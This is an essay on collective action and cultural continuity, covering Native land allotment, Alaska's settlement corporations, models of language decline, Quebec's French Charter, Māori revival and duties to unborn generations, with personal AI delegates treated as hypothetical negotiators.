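### What the satellite images can show

In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, a later version of their work, Dippel, Frye and Leonard measured how the limits on sale affected land use. They used satellite images to compare trust plots with neighbouring plots whose owners had full title. Neighbouring plots should have similar soil and road access, so a difference in use is more likely to come from the type of ownership. Development was 13% more likely on the plots with full title.

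The comparison makes sense because allotment stopped suddenly in 1934. By then some families had full title, while the land of nearby families who were still waiting stayed in trust. But the families who got title early may have differed from the rest, since officials had to judge them competent. So comparing neighbours accounts for differences in land better than for differences between people.

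The result is good evidence that restrictions on sale reduce investment. Banks are reluctant to lend against land they cannot seize, so the owner of a trust plot will struggle to borrow money for a barn. The problem also exists outside reservations. A summary of the study, published on the economics website VoxEU, cites a 1980 estimate that half of all Black-owned land in the rural South was heirs' property, which relatives own jointly in much the same way.

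The study is less informative about whether allotment was a good idea, because both kinds of plot came from allotment. Neither shows how the land would look if the tribe had kept it and decided how to use it. Satellite images can show a ploughed field or a new building, but not whether the person who benefits belongs to the tribe. If a family sold its plot to an outsider who built a hotel, the hotel would count as development, while a meadow that people kept open for ceremonies would count as undeveloped.

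A community can sometimes buy a ceremonial meadow, as the Sioux tribes did at Pe'Sla. But those tribes had to pay for land that their ancestors had once held in common, and poor communities can rarely outbid a hotel.

### Shares that nobody could sell

In Alaska, Congress tried to avoid both reservations and family plots. Oil companies had found a huge field on the Arctic coast and wanted a pipeline, but Native claims covered much of the state. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 ended those claims in exchange for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. It also ended Native hunting and fishing rights based on long use of the land.

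The land went to companies that the Act created, and most of the money went through them too. Twelve regional corporations and about 200 village corporations received land, and a thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, received only money. A person with at least one quarter Native ancestry who was alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol and would normally get 100 shares in a regional corporation. Most also got shares in a village corporation. People born after that date got no shares, though they might inherit some.

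The shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. The limits would end in December 1991, and anyone could then buy. In a hypothetical village corporation with 1,000 shareholders who own 100 shares each, an outsider who bought out 501 of them would control the company, and with it the land where the other 499 hunted and picked berries. Each seller might get a fair price for her own shares, but together the sellers would also decide what happened to their neighbours' land.

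Alaska Native leaders foresaw this and lobbied for a change. Congress amended the Act in 1988 so that the limits on sale would continue after 1991 unless shareholders with a majority of the votes in a corporation chose to end them. The amendments also let corporations issue shares to people born after 1971. Some have done so, including the regional corporations of the Arctic Slope and the NANA region in the north-west.

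Adding younger shareholders costs the older ones money. If a corporation pays $1 million a year to 1,000 people with equal shares, each gets $1,000. If it gives 500 younger people the same number of shares each, everyone gets about $667. The older shareholders, who would lose this money, vote on the change, while younger people have no vote unless they have inherited shares. Some shareholders, to their credit, voted yes.

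Alaska is the best of the three cases for judging bargains between willing parties, though an imperfect one. Native leaders had a real part in the 1971 negotiations and supported the result, but individuals never voted on it. As 1991 approached, when shareholders would be free to sell, those leaders sought a rule that individuals could not sell unless the group agreed. This suggests that people can want to bind themselves together even when each of them might gain by selling, but it doesn't show how many would have sold.

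The Alaska settlement also separated land from hunting rights, though a way of life based on hunting needs both. The corporations got land, but a share in a corporation doesn't give its owner the right to hunt wherever her family used to hunt. The directors also have to consider profit, and they may have good business reasons to cut down a forest that hunters would rather keep.

### Would informed delegates have done better?

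A supporter of personal delegates can object that most of this history is about force. The United States took the Black Hills from hungry people. It imposed allotment on nations that had their own land laws, decided who was competent, and sold the land it called surplus. Swindlers then cheated many of the new owners. A good delegate would have read every deed, known the market price and turned down a bad offer. Bargains between informed and willing people might have gone differently.

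This is right about the largest losses. The government took the Black Hills by ignoring its own three-quarters rule, and no bargaining tool would have prevented that. Better advice to individuals would not have stopped the sale of surplus land. Those losses came from coercion, so they should not count against voluntary exchange. Delegates might also have prevented much of the fraud.

But some of the damage did not require force or fraud. Suppose 100 families own neighbouring plots and graze their animals across all of them. The arrangement is worth $20,000 to each family, or $2 million in total. Each plot sold to an outsider makes the arrangement worth $500 less to every remaining family. A developer offers $21,000 each for the first ten plots. Each of those ten families would gain $1,000 by selling, so each has a reason to accept.

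Grazing is now worth only $15,000 to each of the other 90 families, so the developer offers them $16,000 each, and they accept too. He has paid $210,000 for the first ten plots and $1.44 million for the rest, so the families have received $1.65 million for land that was worth $2 million to them. Nobody lied or misjudged the value of a plot, and each family did better by selling than it would have by refusing at that moment.

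Clever delegates would foresee this, but each one working only for its own family would try to be among the first ten to sell. To avoid the loss, they would have to agree in advance that nobody may sell to an outsider without the others' consent. The Creek and Cherokee had such a rule before allotment, and Alaska's corporations have something close to it today.

Delegates could write that agreement much faster than Congress could, but it would have to bind the heirs, just as the villagers' pact against the $10 offer would have to bind people who come later. It would also have to allow exceptions, because a rule that can never change might trap a family in debt on land it can neither sell nor borrow against, as happened to owners of trust plots. If the families decide on exceptions by majority vote, some will sometimes have to keep land they would rather sell.

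## Can a language survive on individual choices?

The 100 families with neighbouring plots lost their shared grazing because each sale made it worth less to the families who remained. Even without a buyer, people who stop using a language can make it less useful to the remaining speakers in the same way. Ten people who share a language make 45 pairs who can talk in it. If five of them stop using it, only 10 pairs remain, so halving the number of speakers removes more than three quarters of the pairs.

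Toscano Méndez (2012), in *Language Rights as Collective Rights*, points out that a language needs many speakers but no particular one. Any one speaker can therefore stop using it without visibly harming it.

### Patten's public-good argument

In *Protecting Vulnerable Languages* (2018), the political theorist Alan Patten asks whether this pattern can justify laws that protect a language. He starts with Montreal in the 1960s, where parents could choose between French and English public schools. More than 60% of the city's residents spoke French natively, but about 90% of children whose parents natively spoke neither language went to English schools. French speakers also increasingly wanted office jobs in which English helped.

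Patten imagines French-speaking parents who want French to flourish in the city and also want their own children to get ahead. To illustrate the difficulty with invented figures, suppose there are 1,000 such families, and French survives if at least 700 choose French schools. Each family values the survival of French at $8,000 and an English schooling at $2,000.

| | The family chooses English | The family chooses French |
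|---|---|---|
| French survives | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| French does not survive | $2,000 | $0 |

One child makes almost no difference to whether French survives, so each family does $2,000 better by choosing English whatever the others do. If they all choose English, each ends up with $2,000 when it could have had $8,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Patten stresses that the parents may care about French. Even people who regard the language as central to their identity may decide that one school place won't determine whether it survives.

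His other example is conversation in 1950s Belgium, where Dutch speakers generally knew French better than French speakers knew Dutch, so mixed groups tended to use French. If enough Dutch speakers had insisted on Dutch, French speakers would have had a reason to improve theirs, and insisting would eventually have had no downside. Dutch speakers who expected this would have been willing to insist, but only if they were sure others would too. Patten calls this an assurance problem. It should be easier to solve than the school problem, because nobody gains by leaving the insisting to others.

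### Who has to pay for the language?

Patten doesn't think these problems justify every language law. He starts from equal treatment, under which a government offers schools and other services in each language in proportion to demand. He thinks speakers have no right to a successful language, just as believers have no right to a successful religion. The public-good argument can justify exceptions, and he uses two principles to decide which.

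The first is the unanimity principle, which comes from the economist Knut Wicksell and the philosopher John Rawls. Under it, when justice doesn't require a public good, the state may make people pay for it only if nearly all of them agree it is worth the cost. A law that met this test could require French schooling only of families who wanted French protected. Patten remarks that this would not be much of a requirement.

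The second is Ronald Dworkin's principle of correction, which allows the state to restrict choice when free riding makes a good look more expensive than it is. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 families are ready to choose French schools and try to pay 600 others to join them. Each of the 600 asks for $2,000 to compensate for the English schooling it would give up. The bill is $1.2 million, or $12,000 for each paying family, more than French is worth to them. Yet each of the 600 would be $6,000 better off if everybody switched without payment. English speakers get a secure language for nothing. Patten thinks this denies speakers of the weaker language a fair chance to live as they want.

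He looks for a compromise. A law is easier to defend when free riding is likely and would do a lot of damage, and harder to defend when many people don't value the language or would have to give up a lot to protect it. By this standard he finds a fairly strong case for making French speakers in Quebec use French schools, and a much weaker one for making English speakers do so. He also thinks Flanders may sometimes require Dutch at work, because colleagues need some common language and somebody will always have to adapt.

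Patten concedes that the facts fit his argument imperfectly, since only about 3% of French-speaking children in Montreal attended English schools in the 1960s and early 1970s. He suggests that many parents may not yet have seen the advantages of English. That is possible, but it means that people in his main example feared a danger that had not yet materialised.

### A model in which one language always wins

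Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz, then at Cornell University, proposed a mathematical account of how languages decline in *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003). They assume that everyone speaks exactly one of two languages and that people mix freely. The share of people who speak the first language changes as follows:

dx/dt = c[(1 − x) x^a s − x (1 − x)^a (1 − s)]

Here x is the share of people who speak the language, and dx/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The language's status, s, represents the social and economic opportunities it offers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rival language has status 1 − s. The constant c sets the overall pace of change. The exponent a determines how strongly a language's share of speakers affects its attractiveness. If a is 1.31, doubling the share makes the language about two and a half times as attractive.

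The first half of the formula is the rate at which people take up the language, and the second half is the rate at which people give it up. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, the language has a status of 0.4, and c is 0.1 a year. If 7,000 people speak the language, about 75 a year take it up and 87 give it up, so it declines. If 8,500 speak it, about 48 take it up and 42 give it up, so it grows.

Somewhere between these two cases, the gains and losses are equal. Setting the two halves of the formula equal and simplifying gives

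(x / (1 − x))^(a − 1) = (1 − s) / s

With s = 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.5. With a = 1.31, x / (1 − x) must be about 3.7, so x is about 79%. A language with this status declines if less than about 79% of the population speaks it. The balance at that point is unstable, because a small loss of speakers leads to further losses. If the two languages had equal status, the tipping point would be 50%.

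Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. Where they could, they used several censuses spanning a long period. Elsewhere they estimated past language use from the ages of speakers in one recent census, which introduces errors. For Quechua in Peru, they reconstructed part of the history from the share of Catholic masses offered in the language.

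The exponent a averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. They were surprised by how similar it was in such different places, but the tipping point depends heavily on a. At a = 1.56, the language with status 0.4 needs only 67% of the population, while at a = 1.06 it needs 99.9%. The 79% figure therefore illustrates how the model works and would be a poor target for a language board.

The good fit is also limited evidence for the model. Abrams and Strogatz estimated the pace, status, exponent and starting share for their curves, and four adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines. They chose languages that were already endangered, so their data could reveal little about when two languages survive side by side.

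They acknowledge that bilingual societies exist, but suggest that most grew out of separate communities that have only recently begun to mix. They also think that policy, education and advertising can raise a language's status, citing French in Quebec as an example. When they let a language's status rise in response to its decline, their model settles into a stable state with both languages.

### People who speak both

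A Welsh speaker who learns English doesn't normally forget Welsh. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (Mira and Paredes, 2005) therefore adds bilingual people to the model, along with a number k for how similar the two languages are. If the languages are similar enough, the weaker one survives among bilinguals. The model fits figures for Galician and Castilian Spanish in north-western Spain before 1978, with k at 0.80. Someone who speaks only Galician can have a limited conversation with someone who speaks only Castilian, so the result is less encouraging for Basque or Māori, which have little in common with the languages around them.

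Adding bilinguals to a model does not guarantee that both languages survive. In James Minett and William Wang's model, which includes a bilingual group, one language still ends up with all the speakers unless somebody intervenes, according to *Bilingualism beyond a transitional state and its societal stability* (2023). In *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (2025), the numbers of bilinguals and monolinguals can instead rise and fall in cycles. These cycles come from simulations with chosen values, so they show that cycles are possible but not that they are typical.

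Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco (2021), in *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies*, separate two processes that earlier models had merged. First, a person who speaks one language may learn the other during her life. Second, a bilingual parent may pass on only one of her languages, and is more likely to drop the one with less prestige, fewer speakers nearby and less use among bilinguals.

In their model, both languages can last if learning is easy enough. With a death rate of 2% per step and two evenly matched languages, one dies out at a learning rate of 0.02, while at 0.05 both survive and about half the population becomes bilingual. A language with lower prestige can also survive in a small bilingual community whose members prefer to use it. But making the other language easier to learn does not always help. In a simulation of Belgium, this change could dissolve the border between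 the two language areas without making learning easy enough for a stable mixture, and one language then disappeared everywhere.

Louf and colleagues also mapped the languages of Twitter users in 16 countries and regions from 2015 to 2019. They found a sharp border between languages in Belgium and thorough mixing in Catalonia. A realistic model therefore has to allow for both patterns, though five years of tweets is too short a record to show that either will last.

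If these models are roughly right, a family can keep both English and its own language if it keeps using its own language when either would do. That is a smaller sacrifice than giving up English, so it should be easier for delegates to negotiate.

### A promise that depends on other promises

Patten considers contracts as a solution to the assurance problem. Dutch speakers could agree to insist on Dutch, but he thinks such contracts would be very expensive to arrange and enforce. Personal AI delegates could remove much of the expense of arranging them. Each of the 1,000 Montreal families' delegates could promise that its family would choose a French school if at least 699 other families made the same promise. If fewer than 700 families signed, the contract would bind none of them.

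This works well for people who are willing but nervous. A family can sign without fearing that its child will be one of a handful in a French school while everyone else learns English. Enrolment is also easy to check, unlike the language a family speaks at home.

Free riding is harder to stop. If exactly 699 others sign, a family's signature saves French and leaves the family $6,000 better off. If 700 or more others sign, French survives anyway, and signing costs the family $2,000. A delegate that maximizes its own family's gain will sign only if the first case is more than a third as likely as the second, which is unlikely in a large group. The same temptation keeps households away from Dixit and Olson's meeting about the meadow.

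Requiring all 1,000 signatures would remove the temptation but give every family a veto. In Goemans's terms, 700 of the 1,000 choices are threshold actions and the other 300 are surplus. If everyone signed, a lottery could choose which 300 families use English schools. That would be fairer than giving the places to whoever refused to sign, and each family could expect a benefit of $8,600. But a family that stayed out while the others signed would still get $10,000.

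Nobody knows the right threshold for a real language either. In the Abrams and Strogatz model, a slight change in one number can move an estimate a long way. A contract might bind families for ten years and still fail to stop the decline, so a careful delegate would ask for a review date.

Some people have no reason to sign. An immigrant family in Montreal may care little about French, and its delegate would represent it faithfully by refusing. An employer who runs an office in English affects how much French is worth, even though the employer isn't choosing a school. French speakers could pay both to change, and delegates could spare them the legal fees, but they would still be paying the price that Patten considers unfair. Because a contract binds only people who agree to it, it satisfies the unanimity principle almost automatically but can't make the correction that Dworkin's principle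 calls for.

### French spoken because a contract requires it

Even if the contract works, neighbours who speak French to Claire only to avoid a penalty might not give her what she wanted, much as a paid companion is a poor substitute for a friend.

Language seems less fragile than friendship in this respect. When a pharmacist explains a prescription in French because her contract requires it, the customer still understands, and any child listening still hears the language in ordinary use. Most speakers of any language are thinking about what they need to say, not about keeping the language alive. The pharmacist is more like Morauta's tired trumpeter, who played well out of duty, than like the paid friend.

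Jokes, prayers and conversations between old friends are different, since people value them partly because nobody has to take part. A promise about schools largely avoids forcing people to take part, because it gives children the ability to speak French and leaves them to decide what to do with it. The children never signed the contract, though, and may have claims of their own. In Louf and colleagues' model, the language's survival can then depend on which language bilinguals prefer to use, and parents can hardly secure their children's preference by contract.

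### Quebec's Charter of the French Language

Quebec chose a law, the 1977 Charter of the French Language, which many people still call Bill 101. The preamble, in the law firm BLG's annotated *Charter of the French Language*, makes French the language of government and the normal language of work, teaching, trade and business. Children must attend primary and secondary school in French, with exceptions. Some children can get a certificate to attend an English public school, according to Éducaloi's public guide *Rights and Governments*.

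Employers have duties too. *Law 14 (Bill 96)*, a guide from the small-business federation CFIB, lists the right to work in French and a duty to make job offers in French. A 2022 law extended the Charter. Canadian Lawyer's *Ten things you should know about the amendments to Quebec’s Charter* (2022) notes that from June 2025 firms with more than 25 employees, down from 50, would have to take steps to make French their working language.

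The effect on schools was large. OQLF's *Langue et éducation au Québec* (2017), from the province's French-language office, gives the share of pupils with each mother tongue who studied in French:

| Mother tongue | 1971 | 1976 | 1981 | 1991 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| English | 9.5% | 8.2% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 27.9% |
| Another language | 14.6% | 20.3% | 43.4% | 76.4% | 89.4% |

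By 2021 the share was 92% for pupils with another mother tongue and 32% for those with English, according to OQLF's *Étude sur la langue d'enseignement au primaire et au secondaire* (2023). The 32% probably includes both families who chose French freely and families who could not get a certificate.

The table supports the claim that Quebec needed a collective rule, but for a different reason from the one Patten emphasises. In 1976 about 26,000 pupils whose mother tongue was French studied in English. A perfect contract among French-speaking families could have changed the schooling of only those pupils. About 51,000 pupils with another mother tongue also studied in English, and most of their families presumably preferred English and were not free riding on French. The Charter overrode that preference, which a contract among French speakers could not have done.

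It is harder to say whether this was fair to immigrant families than whether it worked. Patten's four considerations give reasons for and against the rule. Many of these families placed little value on French, which counts against it. But newcomers have to learn some common language, and his argument about Flanders suggests that a majority may decide which one.

### What the school figures leave open

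The Charter almost certainly caused most of the change in immigrant schooling. The share of third-language pupils in French schools rose by about 6 points in the five years before 1976 and by 23 points in the five years after. Some of the earlier rise may have come from efforts to make French schools more welcoming and from a previous law, Bill 22. Between 1976 and 1986, the number of pupils whose mother tongue was English fell by 42%, compared with 19% for French. The figures don't show how much of the English decline came from families moving away, or whether the Charter was the reason.

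It is much less clear how far French schooling leads people to live in French. On the island of Montreal, the share of pupils studying in French rose from 61% in 1976 to 80% in 2015, while the share whose mother tongue was French fell from 60% to 40%. So a growing share of pupils study in French but learned another language at home.

The share of pupils whose families have been in the country for at least three generations has fallen by 20 percentage points in 20 years, according to *La mixité dans les milieux de vie selon le groupe linguistique* (Dubreuil, 2025), a study from the province's French-language commissioner. Immigrant children therefore have fewer classmates from long-settled French-speaking families.

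This could be a demographic change that would have hurt French far more without the Charter, or a sign that a rule about classrooms doesn't affect life outside them. College choices offer some evidence, because for a long time students could choose either language after secondary school. OQLF's *Portrait des nouveaux inscrits selon la langue de l'établissement collégial* reports that among new college students on the island of Montreal who had gone to secondary school in French, 18% entered an English college in 2007 and 25% did in 2021.

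Three quarters of these students still chose French when they were free to choose English, so the school rule had done more than postpone a wholesale switch to English. But the trend was towards English, and some who chose it may only have wanted to improve their English before looking for work. The province responded with another collective rule in the Charter, which now limits English colleges to 17.5% of all college students (OQLF 2023).

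### Māori without compulsory Māori schools

The Māori language in New Zealand has depended much more on volunteers. Campaigners petitioned Parliament in 1972, and a movement has worked to revive the language ever since. The state supports this work and recognises Māori as an official language, but parents decide whether their children attend a school that teaches in Māori.

About 4.3% of New Zealanders speak Māori fluently, and about 30% can say more than a few words or phrases, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026). The gap suggests that goodwill toward the language is much more common than fluency. If two New Zealanders met at random, both would be fluent in about one meeting in 540. Doubling the number of fluent speakers would make such meetings four times as common, but each learner sees only her own slow progress.

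*Kia kaua te reo e rite ki te moa, ka ngaro* (2020), whose title is a plea not to let the language die out as the moa bird did, sorts the population by how well people speak Māori and estimates how fast they move between levels. It concludes that Māori was heading for extinction at the learning rates of the time, though better strategies could reverse this. With Welsh data, the same model predicts that Welsh will thrive. Abrams and Strogatz had used Welsh as one of their examples of a dying language, so both forecasts deserve some caution.

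French and Māori were in very different positions, so it would be unfair to conclude from them that compulsion works and voluntary effort fails. French speakers were a large majority in Quebec when the Charter passed and controlled the provincial government. Māori speakers were a small minority after more than a century of attempts to assimilate them. A law requiring every New Zealand child to study in Māori would also have needed far more fluent teachers than the country had.

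Delegates might be more useful to Māori speakers than to French speakers in Montreal, because Māori speakers rarely meet by chance and need help finding one another. Louf and colleagues simulated a pocket of bilinguals who preferred their own language, among people who spoke only the other one, and the pocket lasted. A small conditional contract could help create such a pocket. Suppose a school will open a Māori class if 20 children enrol, and 24 families scattered across a city want one. Each delegate can promise to enrol its family's child if 19 others do. A family that stays out doesn't get a place in the class, so it has little reason to free ride. The school would still have to find a teacher.

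## May the living bargain away what the next generation would inherit?

A school that opens a Māori class for 20 children this year will need another 20 a generation from now. Today's parents can have their delegates promise to enrol the first group, but most of the second group have not been born. Every tradition depends on people who have not yet been born. They cannot instruct a delegate, and whether they ever become members depends partly on what living people decide.

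The conclusions below about AI delegates are inferences from writing on minority cultures, schools and the value of tradition.

### A villager born in 2050

Suppose a girl called Ines will be born in the village with the shrine in 2050. If the festival still exists, she will join the procession at six, carry a banner at 15 and value the festival at $5,000, as her grandparents do. If the road ends the festival in 2027, she will play football on feast days and won't miss it. Someone could build a delegate for Ines and give it a forecast of her wishes, but the villagers' decision determines which of these two forecasts comes true. A delegate given the first forecast would refuse the road, while one given the second would take the money, and either could turn out to have represented her correctly.

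A big enough change to the village might even mean that Ines's parents never meet and other children are born instead. It is then hard to say that the sale harmed anyone born after it, since those people would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Some of Ines's interests, such as schooling, clean water and enough money, are the same either way. If every villager accepts $3,000 and spends it, she gets none of it, much as people born after the Alaska settlement got no shares. If the village instead invested the $3 million and earned 3% a year above inflation, her generation would have $90,000 a year to spend. That would be fairer to her, but it would not settle whether she should grow up with the festival.

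### Policies that create French speakers

Charles Taylor thinks that people who defend a threatened culture often want to influence what kind of person grows up in it. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), he considers the idea that a government might preserve French as a resource, like clean air or a park, for anyone who wants to use it. Most liberals could accept this aim, and he thinks it may explain some of Canada's federal measures on bilingualism, but not Quebec's policies. A city can close a park if nobody visits it, whereas Quebec also tries to ensure that there will be people who want to use French. Taylor writes that such policies "actively seek to create members of the community".

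He sets limits on what a government may do for this purpose. It may not infringe fundamental rights, such as life, liberty, free speech and the free practice of religion. It may restrict less important freedoms, such as the freedom to put up a shop sign in any language, if it has a strong reason. It must also respect people who do not share its goal.

Taylor describes these policies accurately, since a language law that satisfied every living speaker but left no children speaking French would have failed by its supporters' own standards. His justification for them is weaker. He asks what could be more legitimate than the hope that one's identity will never be lost, but that is a hope living people have about what unborn people will be like.

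Taghavi (2010) similarly argues in his article *Taylor* that even if people form their identities in conversation with others, as Taylor says, it does not follow that a state should promote a particular culture. He still agrees with Taylor that a liberalism based on individual rights cannot justify policies to keep a society distinct. Future Montrealers will need some language to grow up in, but English would meet that need.

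### Why saving a culture differs from saving a species

Jürgen Habermas argues in *Multiculturalism* (1994) that nobody can preserve a culture the way a conservation agency can save herons by protecting a marsh. A tradition normally survives because the people who grow up in it become convinced that it is worth continuing. A state can make this possible, but guaranteeing the result would take away the members' freedom "to say yes or no", which they need to make the tradition their own. Habermas thinks this is true even of the Amish, a Christian community that keeps apart from much of modern life.

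In the same volume, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that people who want French Canadian culture to survive want their own descendants to carry it on. They would not be satisfied if Canada paid strangers to practise it on an island in the South Pacific. Their wish therefore concerns particular young people, like that of parents who want their daughter to accept an arranged marriage. Liberals side with the daughter because they care about her autonomy. Appiah thinks the same reasoning applies when a whole generation wants to impose a way of life on the next.

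But he also sees that adults cannot simply leave children to choose, because children start with no values and adults have to give them some. In doing so, adults can partly shape them into people who will want to keep the culture. Ines's family influences her whether it takes her to the procession every year or to football.

Habermas's objection is therefore strong against a guarantee that a culture will survive, but weaker against an upbringing that a person can later reject. Quebec's school rules are closer to such an upbringing, since someone who went to a French school can still learn English or move to Toronto. Taylor is more open to the objection when he describes the aim as keeping a culture distinct "not just now but forever".

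The freedom to say yes or no also seems to count against some sales, although Habermas does not draw this conclusion. Ines's generation can abandon the festival if the villagers keep it, but cannot take it up if the villagers sell the shrine and promise that nobody will ever hold the procession again. The objection can't be absolute, because people drop customs all the time and nobody could keep every one ready for revival. But when a custom merely lapses, descendants can try to revive it from photographs and old people's memories, which a permanent promise is meant to prevent. A 20-year promise would be much easier to defend.

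### Structure and character

In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka looked for a way to protect cultures without preventing them from changing. Kymlicka (2016) explains in *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On* that he wanted to show that anyone who values individual freedom has a reason to care about culture. People choose how to live from the options their culture offers and helps them understand. He calls this the context of choice. On this view, a government may protect a culture's structure from outside threats, but members must be free to change its character.

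Spinner-Halev (2016), in *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, illustrates the idea with indigenous peoples in North America. If such a people had no right to decide who belonged, white settlers could outnumber its members and vote for new rules about land ownership. Protecting the structure means preventing this while still letting members give up old customs.

In the village, the structure might include the council, the school and the local language, while the festival would probably count as character. The law could stop the road company from moving in enough employees to take over the council, but it could not make the villagers keep holding the festival.

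The distinction works poorly for a tradition whose members care about its character. Suppose the village keeps its council, school and language but replaces the procession with a pop concert that the company sponsors. The structure would be intact, but a villager who valued the procession because her great-grandmother walked in it would have lost what she cared about. The difficulty is greater for the Amish, because plain dress, farming and separation from the modern world are much of the reason for having the community. If they all bought cars and computers but kept their dialect and their meetings, the structure would survive, but few of them would find that comforting.

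Kymlicka now agrees with his critics that the distinction was imprecise. Bogoros (1994), in *Culture and the Abstract Individual*, had already argued that it fails on closer examination. Kymlicka could still reply that the disappointed villager has no claim on her neighbours' devotion, which seems right if they have simply lost interest.

A sale is harder to classify. Under the theory, as Spinner-Halev describes it, a culture may change from the inside but is protected from outsiders who may destroy its structure. When 900 villagers take the company's money, the culture's own members are choosing, but they do so because of an outsider's offer. It is unclear under the theory whether the law should treat this as a change of character or as an outside threat.

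It also offers little to people who do not yet exist. Ines will need a context of choice, but the national culture could provide one. Metcalfe (2000), in *Are Cultural Rights Human Rights?*, argues that people have an interest in culture generally and not in any particular culture. Kymlicka had argued in 1989 that nobody can erase a person's upbringing, so people are attached to the culture they already have, and their self-respect depends on it. That argument does not apply to Ines, who has no upbringing yet. He has since conceded that the interest in one's own culture may not hold for very small cultures, or over the long periods in which cultures merge.

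Taylor had made the same objection in a footnote. He thought Kymlicka's argument might work for living people who can flourish only in their own culture, but could not justify measures to keep that culture going through endless future generations.

The philosopher Michel Seymour avoids this problem by valuing peoples themselves. His *Rethinking Political Recognition* (2003) holds that a people has moral worth that does not derive from its members, and that a variety of cultures is insurance against human extinction. This reason for continuity would not depend on Ines's preferences. But it supports having many cultures without showing which ones people must keep, and losing one village festival would almost certainly not endanger humanity.

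### What the living lose if nobody carries on

People alive now might still argue for continuity. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects that many of them would see less point in what they were doing. A cancer researcher whose work might take decades to succeed would be an obvious example.

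They might be upset only because their children and friends would die young, so Scheffler borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. He thinks that many activities would still seem less worthwhile, and concludes that people's confidence in the value of their lives depends, more than they realise, on strangers who will live after them.

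These are untested predictions about how people would react. In a commentary published with the lectures, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that many things would keep their value, including music and friendship. That is plausible, but traditions are probably among the activities that depend most on successors. In an earlier essay, *The Normativity of Tradition* (2010), Scheffler compares a tradition to a home. A home gives someone a familiar place in the world, and a tradition gives her a place in time, among people who came before her and people who will follow. She may see herself as looking after something she received and will hand on.

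Suppose Elena, who is 70, carves masks for the festival and is training two apprentices. The company offers her $3,000 to accept a road that will end the festival in 25 years. A delegate that counts only the festivals she expects to attend would conclude that she loses almost nothing. But if Scheffler is right, the deal would make her work less worthwhile today, because she would be training apprentices for a craft with no future. A good delegate would ask her what she wants to happen after her death, and might then turn the offer down.

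A personal delegate can therefore represent continuity as its principal's own concern, but how much weight this gives the tradition depends on who is alive. Kukathas reports in *Multiculturalism as Fairness* that Kymlicka thinks most people are willing to give up some wider freedom for the sake of their own nation. Seymour disagrees, because people rank their loyalties very differently and change their minds, and some do not care about their culture at all. If he is right, the festival's future could depend on whether this generation happens to include enough people like Elena.

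Elena may also trade away her own concern for the festival's future. If she accepted $50,000 to stop worrying about it, her delegate would have represented her faithfully, but she would not have given up anything on Ines's behalf. Likewise, if she turns down every offer because she wants her grandchildren to carve masks, her refusal is evidence of what she values, but her grandchildren have not agreed to carve them.

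### The Amish children in Wisconsin

The US Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, took their children out of school after the eighth grade, at age 14 or 15. Yoder and Miller belonged to the Old Order Amish, and Yutzy to a related church. Wisconsin required attendance until 16, and a court fined each father $5.

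The fathers accepted basic schooling but objected to high school. They believed it would teach their children to value competition and worldly success at the age when Amish teenagers learn farm and household work and prepare to decide about baptism. They said sending their children to high school would endanger the children's salvation and their own. John Hostetler, a scholar of the Amish, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the community.

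Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer tried to strike a bargain by suggesting a plan that Pennsylvania already used. Under it, Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational class for three hours a week and kept a journal of their work at home. Wisconsin's superintendent of schools refused because he did not think this was equivalent to a high school education. Faster negotiation would not have helped, because the two sides disagreed about what the children needed.

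The Court ruled for the fathers on the basis of their constitutional right to religious freedom. It held that one or two more years of school would do little to advance the state's goals but would seriously interfere with Amish religious practice. The judges also considered that the community had supported itself for nearly 300 years, and saw no evidence that people who left it became a burden on anyone. But Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a way of life based on purely secular considerations would not have qualified for this protection, however admirable it was. An American village could therefore use the case more easily to defend its religious practices than secular traditions such as dances.

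Justice William Douglas dissented in two of the three cases because nobody had asked the children what they wanted. He agreed with the result in Yoder's case because Yoder's 15-year-old daughter, Frieda, had testified that going to high school was against her own religious beliefs. Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that the decision put the child's future at risk, not the parents'. The majority answered that the case was about the parents' rights because the state had prosecuted the parents. It left open what should happen if a child wanted to attend high school and the parents refused.

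Douglas was right that a parent's sincere belief does not show what a child wants. His remedy of asking the child is imperfect. Frieda answered after 15 years of Amish upbringing, in a case against her father, so her answer partly reflected choices that adults had made for her, as Ines's answer will. But asking would at least have revealed any child who already disagreed.

Douglas also noted that many young people leave the Amish. Hostetler had found that one Pennsylvania church lost 30% of its members, and others had reported rates of up to 50%. Habermas, who cites the case in a footnote, could draw some support from these figures, because they show that some young Amish do reject the life they were raised in. Their church also asks them to choose baptism for themselves in late adolescence. But the figures also support Douglas, since people who leave with only eight years of schooling have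 fewer careers open to them.

Applied to delegates, his dissent suggests that a 14-year-old could have her own in negotiations about her schooling. That would help with a contract that binds families for a few years, but not with one that binds them for 50, because most of the children it affected would not yet be born when their parents signed it.

### A council that outlives its voters

A group agent might seem better placed to protect Ines, because it can still exist when she is born. The village council could invest the company's money for her generation and hold the company to its promises after everyone who voted for the deal has died.

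But the council of 2027 gets its authority from voters in the 2020s. Those voters may want things their descendants would not, and they may gain from a sale that leaves their descendants much worse off. The road company will probably exist in 2050 too, but that doesn't make it a representative of the drivers of 2050.

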